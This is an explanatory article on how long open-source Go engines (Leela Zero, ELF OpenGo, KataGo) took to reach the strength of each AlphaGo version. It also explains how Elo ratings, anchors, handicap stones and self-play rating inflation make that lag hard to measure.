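# How long open Go engines took to match AlphaGo, and how the lag is measured

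## The Go programs, their dates and how playing strength is rated

AlphaGo is a series of programs that play Go, an old East Asian board game in which two players compete to surround territory. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, wrote them. In March 2016 the version later called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, and DeepMind revealed the even stronger AlphaGo Zero that October. Since then volunteers and other companies have published Go programs that anyone can download, and these also play better than any human. The usual estimate is that it took one to two years for one of these programs to match each version of AlphaGo.

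Nobody has measured the lag directly, because no AlphaGo version ever played an open engine (a Go program whose code and trained network anyone can download). Outsiders cannot arrange a match now, because DeepMind kept its networks private. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, point out that DeepMind published its general search and training algorithms but neither the source code nor the weights, the millions of numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. According to the introductory page of Leela Zero, the earliest of the three main open engines, anyone who got hold of AlphaGo Zero's weights could load them into Leela Zero and have a program "about as strong", provided they also had a few of Google's AI chips, called TPUs.

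In the week Leela Zero's code appeared, a Go forum user asked what DeepMind would lose by releasing the weights, in the thread *Leela-zero project* (Isla, 2017). Another user replied that DeepMind might lose little by releasing the weights alone, but that the implementation details were the reason Google had invested.

Any date for catching up is therefore an inference. "Parity" here means an expected score of 50% between two programs on stated hardware with stated thinking time. The "lag" is the time from a stated date for an AlphaGo version to the date when an open engine reached parity with it. The same network plays better on a faster machine, so a lag is not quite definite unless the hardware and thinking time are specified.

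### The open engines

All three engines follow the method of AlphaGo Zero, in which a neural network starts out knowing only the rules, plays an enormous number of games against itself, and learns from the results. According to Tanksley and Wunsch, attempts to replicate the earlier AlphaGo had failed, largely because it first trained on hundreds of thousands of games by strong humans, and few people could get that much data. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but it still required a great deal of computing. According to Leela Zero's page, recomputing AlphaGo Zero's weights would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware.

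Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had already written the Go program Leela, started Leela Zero and asked volunteers to share the work on their home computers. Facebook's AI research group built ELF OpenGo. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes the program as an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general successor to AlphaGo Zero. David J. Wu of the trading firm Jane Street wrote KataGo, mainly to find out how much less computing power training could use.

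| Engine | Maker | Computing used for training | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Gian-Carlo Pascutto and volunteers | Volunteers' own machines | Code public 24–25 October 2017; volunteer training games under way by 15 November 2017 |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook AI Research | About 2,000 GPUs for two weeks (final model) | Prototype 2 May 2018; final model 13 February 2019 |
| KataGo | David J. Wu, with support from Jane Street | Fewer than 50 GPUs in each of the first three runs, then volunteers | First run and release February 2019; second run May–June 2019; third run December 2019–June 2020; public distributed run since |

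The programs took very different amounts of computing to train. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, puts DeepMind's main AlphaZero run for Go at about 41 TPU-years and the ELF run at about 74 GPU-years (a GPU is a graphics card, the usual hardware for neural networks). KataGo's second run took about 1.4 GPU-years. An open engine's arrival date therefore partly reflects who could pay for the computing, as well as how hard the method was to copy.

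The dates also mark different kinds of event. Tian and Zitnick (2018) announced the prototype in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* and released a finished model that had already beaten professionals. The later release, which Facebook (2019) announced the following February, was a new model that the team had retrained from scratch over 20 million games of self-play. Leela Zero's first date marks the publication of a program without a trained network. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the code repository as created on 24 October 2017. Isla's forum post went up that evening on the American west coast, when it was already 25 October in Europe, and most writers use the later date. The instructions Isla quoted described the volunteer effort as still in preparation.

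Three weeks later the volunteers' machines were generating games. In *Leela Zero + AutoGTP for Windows released* (2017), a forum thread that a user called kris opened for them, an early tester reported that the program "plays like crazily random". In one four-move game in the thread, each side placed one stone and then passed, and White won by the 7.5 points it gets as compensation for moving second.

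### Where the figure of one to two years comes from

The figure has no clear source as a statement about playing strength. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), a study of human players, contains the closest published statement. It describes two kinds of AI program as coming out "sequentially, about 1.5 years apart". These are AlphaGo, dated by its victory over Lee Sedol on 15 March 2016, and Leela Zero, dated by its release on 25 October 2017. The two dates are 589 days apart, or a little over 19 months.

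That interval suited their purpose. They wanted to know whether professionals learn more from a machine's moves, which AlphaGo's games showed, or from the win probabilities and lines of play behind those moves, which an open program can display, so they needed the dates on which each kind of information reached players. Leela Zero had no trained network on its first day, but its strength then did not affect the study's design.

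*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) announced DeepMind's new method on 18 October 2017, and Leela Zero's code followed within a week. The open-source response therefore took only the last seven of the 589 days. The rest of the "1.5 years" is the gap between two of DeepMind's own public events, the match in Seoul and the announcement of AlphaGo Zero.

Karlsson later cites the study in a popular essay on how Go players improved after AlphaGo, saying that the shift in human play came "18 months after AlphaGo", coinciding with Leela Zero's release. The figure now describes when people got better. Readers could easily infer that an open equivalent of AlphaGo existed after 18 months, but neither Karlsson nor Shin and colleagues claim this.

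Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) studied much the same question in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* but chose a different program. They identify Pascutto's original Leela as the first open-access AI program and date it to 2017, "shortly after" the Lee Sedol match. Depending on the month, the gap is about nine to 21 months, again measured from a match to a release.

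The figure of one to two years has lasted because many pairs of dates produce it. The ELF prototype came about 16 months after AlphaGo Master's online games in January 2017. ELF's final model came just under 16 months after the announcement of AlphaGo Zero, and KataGo's second run ended about 20 months after that announcement. These similar results make the figure look more reliable than it is. Other pairs fall outside the range. The ELF prototype came only six and a half months after the announcement of AlphaGo Zero, and KataGo's third run ended 32 months after it. "One to two years" is best read as a rule of thumb that people get by subtracting release dates. The subtraction doesn't show whether the two programs were equally strong, and judging that takes some knowledge of how the programs play and how ratings work.

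### Go and how the programs play it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection that their stones occupy or surround, and the higher total wins. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives a fixed bonus called komi. It is typically 7.5 points, and the half point prevents ties.

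Players of unequal strength can even the game with handicap stones, which are extra black stones placed on the board for the weaker player before White's first move. Go players traditionally measure a difference in strength by the number of stones needed to make the game even. One amateur rank corresponds to roughly one stone. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 dan to 9 dan, with steps much smaller than a stone. A professional rank reflects past achievement and does not normally go down, so two 9 dan players can differ a good deal in current strength. Stones also do not convert to rating points at a fixed rate, because an extra stone decides more games between strong players than between beginners.

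The programs combine a neural network with a tree search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the design that all three open engines adopted. The network takes a position and its recent history and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses the probabilities to choose which lines to examine and the estimates to evaluate the resulting positions.

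One step of this search is a playout. It starts at the current position and walks down the tree of moves examined so far, choosing at each point the move with the highest value of a formula. In KataGo's version, as Wu gives it, the value of a move $c$ is

$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

where $V(c)$ is the average evaluation of everything found so far below that move, $P(c)$ is the network's initial probability for it, and $N(c)$ is the number of playouts that have already gone through it. The sum runs over all the moves available at that point. When the walk arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, has the network evaluate it once, and updates the averages on the way back up.

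Suppose a position has received 100 playouts. Move A has an initial probability of 60% and has had 79 of them, while move B has an initial probability of 5% and has had one. The second term of the formula is about 0.08 for A and about 0.28 for B, so B gets the next playout unless its average evaluation is worse than A's by more than about 0.19. The search therefore gives most playouts to moves the network rates highly but still checks the others occasionally. When the time is up, the program normally plays the move with the most playouts.

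Projects use different terms for the steps of a search. Silver and colleagues call them simulations, and the ELF team calls them rollouts. KataGo's ratings use visits, a count that can include work carried over from the previous move's search. Despite the name, a modern playout does not continue to the end of the game, whereas the search steps of older Go programs did.

Playing strength depends heavily on search. In DeepMind's own ratings, AlphaGo Zero's network scored about 2,100 points lower when it simply played its most probable move than when it searched. A statement that a network is "as strong as AlphaGo Zero" is therefore incomplete without a number of playouts, or a machine and a time per move.

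Network size complicates comparisons of playing strength. It is usually written as blocks times filters, such as 20x256. Blocks are stacked layers of processing, and filters (Wu calls them channels) are the separate features each layer computes. AlphaGo Zero had 20 blocks in its three-day training run and 40 in its final form. KataGo's second run started at 6x96 and grew in stages to 20x256. Larger networks judge positions better, but the arithmetic for each position grows roughly with the number of blocks times the square of the number of filters, so a 20x256 network needs about eight times as much as a 10x128 one. A test at equal playouts therefore favours the larger network, and a test at equal time reduces that advantage. KataGo's published tables, for instance, use a fixed search size rather than a fixed time.

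### Elo ratings and their anchors

Almost every claim about the strength of these programs comes as an Elo rating, on a scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one player's rating is $D$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

A gap of zero gives an $E$ of 50%, meaning the players are evenly matched. For a gap of 200 points, $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.316, and $E$ is 1/1.316, or 76%, which Silver and colleagues round to 75%. For a gap of 400 points, $10^{-1}$ is 0.1, and $E$ is 1/1.1, or 91%, which is ten wins for every loss.

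The formula can also be rearranged as $D = 400 \log_{10}(E/(1-E))$ to get the rating gap from a match result. A score of 90–10 gives about 380 points and 99–1 gives about 800. A score of 100–0 gives no finite answer, because it fits any gap that is large enough. Luck is a less serious problem in close matches. A 55–45 result is quite ordinary over 100 games between equal players, but taken at face value it implies a gap of 35 points.

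The arithmetic assumes that rating gaps add up. If A scores 76% against B, and B scores 76% against C, the model predicts that A will score 91% against C. Real programs may not fit this prediction, since one may have a weakness that a particular opponent exploits. According to KataGo's page, its ratings, which come mostly from games among KataGo's own networks, probably do not carry over exactly to other programs, and even between two KataGo networks 400 points apart, the direct result might not be precisely ten to one.

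The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player on a list leaves its predictions unchanged. A single rating therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the zero point with an anchor, a player whose rating everyone agrees on. The last network of KataGo's third run is rated 1,919 in the project's tables, and AlphaGo Zero is rated 5,185 in DeepMind's. The two lists have different zero points, so subtracting one rating from the other doesn't measure the difference in strength.

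Joining two rating lists requires players who appear on both and who win and lose often enough for their results to be informative. This is hard even when anyone can run both programs. For a late Leela Zero network, KataGo's page gives only a "very roughly" estimated range of 1,250 to 1,450 on its own scale, because the available tests had used different settings and hardware.

Chess programs could be compared through a shared opponent. As Tanksley and Wunsch note, AlphaZero played 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a strong engine that is free to download, and lost only six. The open chess program that copied AlphaZero could also be tested against top conventional engines. In Go, the only comparable benchmark was the best human players, who could no longer compete. DeepMind's rating tournament included three older programs, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo, but they are so much weaker that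 they would lose nearly every game to either AlphaGo or a mature open engine. Professionals are closer to a shared opponent, since both AlphaGo and open engines played them. But AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its games against professionals and the ELF prototype won all 20, and by the formula above neither result puts an upper limit on the winner's rating.

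## What DeepMind measured and published about each AlphaGo version

DeepMind tested the AlphaGo versions against one another only in internal games, which outsiders know of through two *Nature* papers, a few talks and some charts. These sources are enough to date most versions to within a few months and to estimate the strength gap between Master and Zero fairly well, but the gap between Lee and Master only roughly.

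### When each version existed

AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, grew out of AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Silver, Huang and colleagues described AlphaGo Fan in January 2016 in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. DeepMind first described AlphaGo Lee in the AlphaGo Zero paper of October 2017. In that paper, Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Lee had larger networks than AlphaGo Fan, learned to judge positions from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself, and took several months to train.

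Master played online around New Year 2017 under the account names Magister and Master (Fortune, 2017). In May it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, at a summit in Wuzhen, China. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, gave a talk there on 24 May. Okun (2017), in *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient*, reported from the talk that Master had trained entirely on games its predecessors played against themselves. According to the October paper, Master began from human games and kept some hand-designed inputs from AlphaGo Lee.

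| Version | Training | First public games | First description |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Several months, finished by March 2016 | 9–15 March 2016, against Lee Sedol | Paper, 18 October 2017 |
| AlphaGo Master | Weeks, finished by about New Year 2017 | Online, around New Year 2017 | Talk, 24 May 2017; paper, 18 October 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | About 3 days, probably before 7 April 2017 | None | Paper, 18 October 2017 |
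| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | About 40 days, probably finished by 13 September 2017 | None | Paper, 18 October 2017 |

DeepMind never gave calendar dates for the two Zero runs, so the dates in the table are bounds. They come from *Nature*'s processing dates for the paper, which a user copied from the journal's website into the forum thread *AlphaGo second paper released* (pookpooi, 2017). *Nature* received the paper on 7 April 2017, accepted it on 13 September and published it online on 18 October. The journal therefore had a manuscript more than six weeks before Master played Ke Jie. On the last day of that event, 50 days after *Nature* received the manuscript, Hassabis and Silver (2017) said in *AlphaGo's next move* that they planned to publish one more paper later that year and hoped other developers would use it to build strong programs.

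The three-day run produced the paper's main result, so the April manuscript very likely included it. The 40-day run is harder to date. DeepMind tuned the 40-day run's search settings with the network from the three-day run, so it came second, and the team could have added it while revising the paper. If the accepted version included its results, the 40-day run began by early August at the latest.

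Counting from 7 April instead of the announcement on 18 October adds 194 days to any lag behind the three-day Zero. The ELF prototype's lag, for example, grows from six and a half months to almost 13. Counting from April measures how far ahead DeepMind was, while counting from October measures how long outsiders needed once they had the method.

### The 2017 ratings and what anchors them

The October paper includes a tournament in which every program had five seconds per move. Zero and Master each ran on one machine, while the two older versions each ran on many.

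| Program | Elo rating | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

The three-day Zero, which used a 20-block network, did not take part and so has no rating on this scale. It beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, but the rating of 5,185 belongs to the 40-block version. People often quote the two results together as if one program had achieved both.

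Early accounts of Master's hardware varied. Okun reported that it used a single TPU and a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation. In *AlphaGo Retiring Only From The Public, Not From Research*, pookpooi quoted a press article that described one machine with second-generation TPUs, and added that Silver had said it had four chips. The October paper confirms that there were four TPUs but does not state their generation. A developer of the Japanese program DeepZenGo complained at the time that first- and second-generation TPUs differ a good deal.

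For the 2016 paper, DeepMind anchored the scale by setting Fan Hui at 2,908, his professional rating at the time, and rated the programs relative to him. Only ten games link his rating to AlphaGo Fan's. He lost all five formal games and won two of the five faster, informal ones. DeepMind pooled all ten and ignored the difference in time limits. AlphaGo's eight wins in ten imply a gap of 241 points, close to the 232 shown in the paper. Nine wins would have implied a gap of 382 points, and seven wins a gap of 147. The position of the whole scale relative to human ratings is therefore uncertain by 100 points or more.

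In 2017 the team kept the new ratings on the earlier scale by fixing AlphaGo Fan and the tournament's three older programs at their previous values. They also included AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues write that without human results, AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias", which arises when a program mostly plays other versions of itself. They list no human games for Master or Zero among the inputs, although Master had just played 60, so ratings above 3,739 are based only on games between programs.

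Both papers print the rating formula with an exponential function where the usual version has a power of ten. This looks like a notation error, because the caption of the 2017 chart equates a 200-point lead with a 75% chance of winning, which fits the usual formula, while the printed one would give 62%.

### Testing the ratings against match results

DeepMind also played two 100-game matches under the conditions of the Seoul match against Lee Sedol: two hours per side, then three overtime periods of 60 seconds per move, with Chinese rules and a komi of 7.5 points. In the first, the 20-block Zero, after 72 hours of training, won 100–0 against the exact version of AlphaGo Lee that had played in Seoul. Zero used four TPUs and AlphaGo Lee used 48. In the second, the 40-block Zero beat Master 89–11.

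Zero's lead of 327 points is the best measured of the gaps between AlphaGo versions. The second match is a fair test of it because DeepMind calculated the ratings from the five-second games alone. The Elo formula predicts about 87 wins in 100 for a lead of that size. Zero won 89, which implies a lead of 363 points. With only 100 games, any lead from about 260 to 470 points is plausible, so the result is consistent with the ratings. The two programs also had far more time per move in the match than in the tournament, so their relative strength does not seem to depend much on thinking time.

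Master's lead over AlphaGo Lee is 1,119 points. The formula gives AlphaGo Lee about one win in 630 games, compared with about one in 100 for a gap of 800 points and one in 5,600 for a gap of 1,500. DeepMind would have needed hundreds or thousands of even games to tell these gaps apart, and the paper does not report how many it played. The tournament also included no program rated between AlphaGo Lee (3,739) and Master (4,858) that could have split the gap into two measurable steps.

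The rating software, BayesElo, still produces a number in such a case. It starts from a prior assumption about how far apart in strength players are likely to be and adjusts it to fit the results. When one side wins nearly every game, the prior strongly influences the number. Far less evidence supports the figure 1,119 than the figure 327, though the two look equally exact.

The 100–0 match has the same weakness, since it shows only that the three-day Zero was more than roughly 600 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee. With a 600-point lead, Zero would have won all 100 games about 4% of the time. The chance of a sweep rises to 37% at 800 points and 85% at 1,119.

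The order of the versions is clear. But an open engine that had reached AlphaGo Lee's level would have needed to gain somewhere between several hundred and well over a thousand Elo points to match Master, and DeepMind's even games cannot narrow that range.

### The three-stone statement

Handicap games could reduce the uncertainty about the strength gap between two unequal programs, because extra stones for the weaker one bring the score closer to even, where each result gives more information. In Wuzhen, Silver said that DeepMind had measured its programs this way. Okun reports that AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to the best earlier programs, that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three, and that Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

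In the same talk, Silver warned that these stones do not necessarily convert into handicaps against people. Professionals at the event suggested one reason is that AlphaGo plays slackly when it is ahead, so a version that starts with three extra stones may let its opponent back into the game. In an online question session in October 2017, quoted by pookpooi, Silver said that the networks had no special training for handicap play and that AlphaGo is especially good at beating weaker versions of itself. He did not think the results applied to handicap games against humans "in any meaningful way".

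Silver also said in October that the team had not played handicap games against people. But Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who placed AlphaGo's stones in its matches, had played some informally. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P* quoted him in January 2018 as saying that Master had beaten him in slow games even though he had a four-stone handicap. Huang is a strong amateur, so his losses are little evidence of how many stones a top professional would need.

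The three-stone figures are more useful as a check on the ratings. AlphaGo Lee's three stones over AlphaGo Fan correspond to 595 rating points, while Master's three stones over AlphaGo Lee correspond to 1,119, nearly twice as many for the same handicap. On the day of the talk, pookpooi noticed part of this in the thread *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*. Pookpooi read ratings of about 3,700 for AlphaGo Lee and 4,800 for Master off Silver's slide and calculated 366 points per stone. The Go server KGS counts 230 points for one amateur rank. At 230 points per stone, Master would be at about 4,400.

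A handicap stone is worth more between stronger players, so some increase is expected. In the 2016 paper, DeepMind gave three older programs four stones each and rated them again. The handicap raised Pachi, the weakest, by 458 rating points, Zen by 525 and Crazy Stone, the strongest, by 597.

Comparing these four-stone games with Silver's three stones requires converting both handicaps to free moves. White kept its komi in the four-stone games, so the handicap was worth three free moves. According to pookpooi, the games between AlphaGo versions had no komi, and Silver and colleagues count three stones without komi as two and a half free moves.

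| Pairing | Rating points | Free moves | Points per free move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi, with and without handicap | 458 | 3 | 153 |
| Zen, with and without handicap | 525 | 3 | 175 |
| Crazy Stone, with and without handicap | 597 | 3 | 199 |
| AlphaGo Lee over AlphaGo Fan | 595 | 2.5 | 238 |
| AlphaGo Master over AlphaGo Lee | 1,119 | 2.5 | 448 |

The value of a free move rises gradually through the first four rows and then almost doubles. Part of the jump may come from rounding, because Silver said only that each version beat its predecessor at three stones. Master might have managed nearly four, which would lower its figure to about 320. DeepMind published no scores for these games, so nobody can check this.

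Still, the simplest reading is that the 1,119-point gap overstates Master's lead over AlphaGo Lee. If each handicap stone is worth as many points as it was between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Fan, three stones would put Master only about 600 points above AlphaGo Lee. Master's and Zero's ratings could both be several hundred points too high relative to AlphaGo Lee's without contradicting any match result that DeepMind released.

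### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind's later programs seem to provide more measurements on the same scale. AlphaZero learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, with a separate network for each. In December 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that after 13 days of training, AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero. Both programs ran on four first-generation TPUs, each roughly as fast as a Titan V graphics card. Each had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. That score implies a lead of 78 Elo points.

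The paper shows AlphaZero's Go rating only as a curve, based on games played at one second per move. The opening post of a forum thread, *MuZero beats AlphaZero*, gives ratings read off the published graphs of about 4,980 for AlphaZero and 4,884 for the three-day AlphaGo Zero. The 96-point difference corresponds to an expected score of 63% for AlphaZero, which is close to its result in the match.

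Comparing these values with the 2017 table would put the three-day Zero 26 points above Master, a ranking that no published match supports. By contrast, 9to5Google's *New DeepMind AlphaGo version returns to win one final, decisive game* (2017) reports that Zero needed 21 days in the 40-day run to overtake the version that beat Ke Jie. A larger network can learn more slowly at first, so the two claims do not strictly conflict. But one rating comes from games at one second per move and the other from games at five, and a 26-point difference is far too small to be reliable when the conditions differ that much.

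MuZero plans ahead with a model of the game that it has learned. The same post gives it a rating of about 5,161, just below the 40-day Zero, based on a graph of games at 800 simulations per move. According to the post, another graph from the MuZero paper shows MuZero ahead of AlphaZero at thinking times from 0.1 to 20 seconds per move and behind at 20 to 50 seconds. A user called lightvector explains in the thread that MuZero's model of the board gets less accurate the further ahead it searches, while AlphaZero applies the real rules and always has the correct position. Their relative strength therefore depends on thinking time, and an open engine that matched one of these ratings would have matched it only at that setting.

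## Ratings from self-play and why they run too high

In its first year, Leela Zero's published rating rose far above AlphaGo's. In July 2018 the strength graph on the project's website stood near 12,000, while DeepMind had rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. Taken literally, that gap of 6,800 points means AlphaGo Zero would win about one game in $10^{17}$, yet Leela Zero was still losing about four games in five to the ELF prototype. chut, in *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* (2018), asked a Go forum how to make sense of such numbers. By April 2020 the graph had reached 16,000, and gennan, in *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines* (2020), used that figure to estimate that a perfect player would rate no higher than 21,600.

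### How Leela Zero's graph worked

The project gave random play a rating of zero. Whenever a new network beat the current best one, the project converted the match score into an Elo gap and added it to the old network's rating:

$$R_n = R_{n-1} + 400 \log_{10}\frac{w_n}{1-w_n}$$

where $w_n$ is the share of games that network $n$ won against network $n-1$. No other opponent affected the rating, so a network's position on the graph was the sum of every step since random play.

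The graph and DeepMind's ratings therefore have different zero points, but the bigger problem is that the gaps on the graph were too wide.

The best demonstration that the ratings ran too high is the ELF prototype, listed as ELF v0, whose rating rose even though the network never changed. The project regularly tested its newest network against ELF v0 and rated ELF v0 from the result. Its rating rose from 11,198 on 4 May 2018 to 12,080 on 30 July. A forum user called Vargo objected to calling the scale "Elo" when a player could climb 900 points on it without getting any stronger.

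DeepMind's training curves rest on broader evidence than Leela Zero's chain of ratings, in which an error in one match carried over into every later rating. Silver and colleagues rated successive versions of AlphaGo Zero from games against each other and also tested them against baseline players with known ratings. An early AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), describes a tournament among versions of AlphaZero that included AlphaGo Lee as the anchor for Go.

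### Luck at the gate

Leela Zero borrowed its gating rule from AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind had each candidate network play 400 games against the current best and replaced the old network only if the candidate won more than 55%, which corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. Leela Zero used a sequential test, which stops once the evidence is clear enough. Its FAQ says that a candidate passes when the test gives 95% confidence in a 55% win rate. The Chinese text of the FAQ, but not the English, adds that the project's Elo figures may not be very accurate, although the test can still show which network is stronger.

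Some candidates pass this kind of gate by luck. In chut's thread, the user jlt calculated that a candidate exactly as strong as the current best has about a 1 in 39 chance of winning at least 220 games out of 400. If it must win more than 220, the chance drops to about 1 in 50. A lucky candidate still raises the graph by 35 points or more, and no unlucky candidate lowers it.

Better candidates benefit from luck too. The table below applies the binomial distribution to a 400-game match with a pass mark of 220 wins.

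| True gain over the current best | Chance of passing | Average gain recorded after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3% | 41 points |
| 10 points | 8% | 42 points |
| 35 points | 52% | 48 points |
| 70 points | 98% | 71 points |

The self-play graph is nearly right when networks improve in big jumps, but it overstates the gain about fourfold when they improve by 10 points at a time. Inflation therefore gets worse as real progress slows down. As an extreme case, a user called moha pointed out in the forum thread *LZ's progression* that if a bug made every network play at random, the graph would still climb, because a few percent of the candidates would pass by luck.

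Leela Chess Zero, a sister project that applies the same method to chess, dropped the gate but kept adding up the rating differences. *Self Elo* (Borrmann, 2018), a discussion on that project's mailing list, describes a simulation of 100 networks, each truly one point stronger than the last and each tested over about 450 games. The rating curves rose by 100 points on average but varied widely. The error in one match is about 12 points, so after 100 matches the accumulated error is about 120, more than the real gain. Without a gate, these errors are as likely to lower the curve as to raise it, but another participant, Trevor G, pointed out that a gate removes the downward ones. If only one candidate in 20 passes a test at 95% confidence, luck could explain most of the passes.

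### Learning to beat one opponent

Even a perfectly measured win rate against the previous network may not carry over to other opponents. Each new network learns from games played by the current best one, so it trains on the positions that its predecessor tends to reach. The two also share most of their habits and blind spots. Their common mistakes cancel out when they play each other, so a small improvement can decide many games. A program with a different style may lead them into positions where that improvement doesn't matter.

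In May 2018, a forum user called jokkebk noticed a possible case of inflated ratings. ELF v0 had won 93% of its games against Leela Zero's network #132. Four promotions later, Leela Zero's rating graph had risen by 150 points, which should have cut ELF's score to about 85%, but ELF won 94% of its games against #136. Chance may explain part of this, because Leela Zero won so few games that a handful of results could change the estimate a lot.

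The problem can become extreme on a small board. For *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), Morandin, Amato and colleagues adapted Leela Zero to a 7×7 board. In several runs, every round of training produced at least one network that solidly beat the previous best. This continued until the team ended each run, even after the style of play had stopped changing. When the team matched networks from different stages, it easily found circles of three or more in which each network regularly beat the next, sometimes by very large margins.

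Part of the explanation is specific to the small board. At the komi Morandin and colleagues used, White wins on 7×7 with perfect play, so once a network had nearly mastered White, its play as Black drifted at random as it searched for tricks. They thought this problem mattered only on 7×7. They acknowledged some Elo inflation in the full-size Leela Zero project, but noted that tests against fixed opponents and much older networks had confirmed real improvement.

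Circles do occur on the full board. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes one in DeepMind's published results for two stripped-down versions of AlphaGo and the older program Zen. The version that relied on its value network, which estimates who will win, scored 70% against the version that relied on its policy network, which suggests moves. The policy version won every game against Zen, and Zen scored 60% against the value version. Elo ratings fitted to DeepMind's results predict the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. A single rating per program cannot describe results like these, though no circle this pronounced is on record among Leela Zero's full-size networks.

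### Adding up small gaps

Adding up the rating gaps between successive networks can stretch the scale, even if every match is measured perfectly and no network specialises. Go programs of this type are bad at ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, and Tian and colleagues found that ELF never fully mastered them. Suppose a misread ladder decides 20% of games at even odds, the other games follow the Elo formula exactly, and the last network in a run is 1,000 points stronger than the first in those other games.

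| How the run is rated | Total gap |
|---|---|
| One match between first and last | about 380 points |
| Two steps | about 620 points |
| Five steps | about 770 points |
| Ten steps | about 790 points |

The last network scores 90% in the direct match, because it loses one game in ten because of ladders, however strong it becomes. This ceiling has little effect on matches between close neighbours, so adding up the rating gaps from those matches gives a larger lead than any direct match would.

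Adding rating gaps can also understate the total, as a user called dfan showed with a number game in *LZ's progression*. Alice picks a random number from 1 to 100, Bob from 51 to 150 and Carol from 101 to 200, and the higher number wins. Bob scores 87.5% against Alice, and Carol scores the same against Bob. Chaining the two results predicts that Carol will score 98% against Alice, but she always wins. Whether a chain overstates the gap therefore depends on how the players lose games, and only matches between distant networks can show this.

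### ELF's comparison of three ratings

The ELF team had the computing power to check a self-play curve against a better measure. Tian and colleagues rated the team's final training run, which lasted 1.5 million steps, in three ways. They first chained models saved every 25,000 steps, then chained models saved every 50,000 steps. Finally, they had all the models in the second set play one another and rated them by a method called Nash averaging.

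Balduzzi and colleagues devised Nash averaging at DeepMind for situations in which some players are near-copies of others or beat one another in circles. It starts with the score $p_{ij}$ of every network $i$ against every other network $j$, and converts each score to log-odds, $\ln(p_{ij}/(1-p_{ij}))$. This is zero for an even match and positive for the stronger side. Now imagine two people who each choose a mixture of networks, such as 70% of one and 30% of another, and are paid the average log-odds of their mixture against the opponent's. At least one mixture is unbeatable, in the sense that no other mixture does better than break even against it. If there are several, the method takes the most evenly spread one. With $q_j$ as the share of network $j$ in that mixture, the rating of network $i$ is

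$$n_i = \sum_j q_j \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$$

If one network beats all the others, the mixture contains only that network, and every other network's rating is its log-odds of beating the best. If three networks beat each other in a circle by equal margins, each makes up a third of the mixture and all three get a rating of zero.

Adding copies of a player doesn't distort Nash averaging. Balduzzi and colleagues take three players, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, and then add a second copy of C. A simple average of the log-odds then puts B the equivalent of 400 Elo points above A, only because B beats both copies of C. Nash averaging still rates all the players equal. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) calls this immunity to copies a key property of the method. It matters for a training run, where many saved models are almost the same player.

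For ELF, both chained ratings rose fairly steadily, but the one built from 25,000-step intervals rose higher. Both came from the same training run and differed only in how often the team sampled it. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to the curved shape of the Elo formula, which makes a rating grow with the number of pairs. Lucky promotions cannot explain it, because ELF's run had no gate. Tian and colleagues also note that a chained rating keeps rising as long as each model beats the one just before it, regardless of its results against earlier models.

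The Nash average fell between 300,000 and 400,000 steps, but the self-play ratings did not show the decline. Each model's self-play rating is based only on its games against its immediate predecessor, so it can rise even when the model gets worse against the others.

Games against the ELF prototype, whose strength was fixed, also showed less improvement than the chain did. The new model's results fluctuated throughout training, and the fluctuations did not shrink when the team made the training adjustments smaller. The model matched the prototype after about a million training steps and scored about 60% against it at the end, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 rating points.

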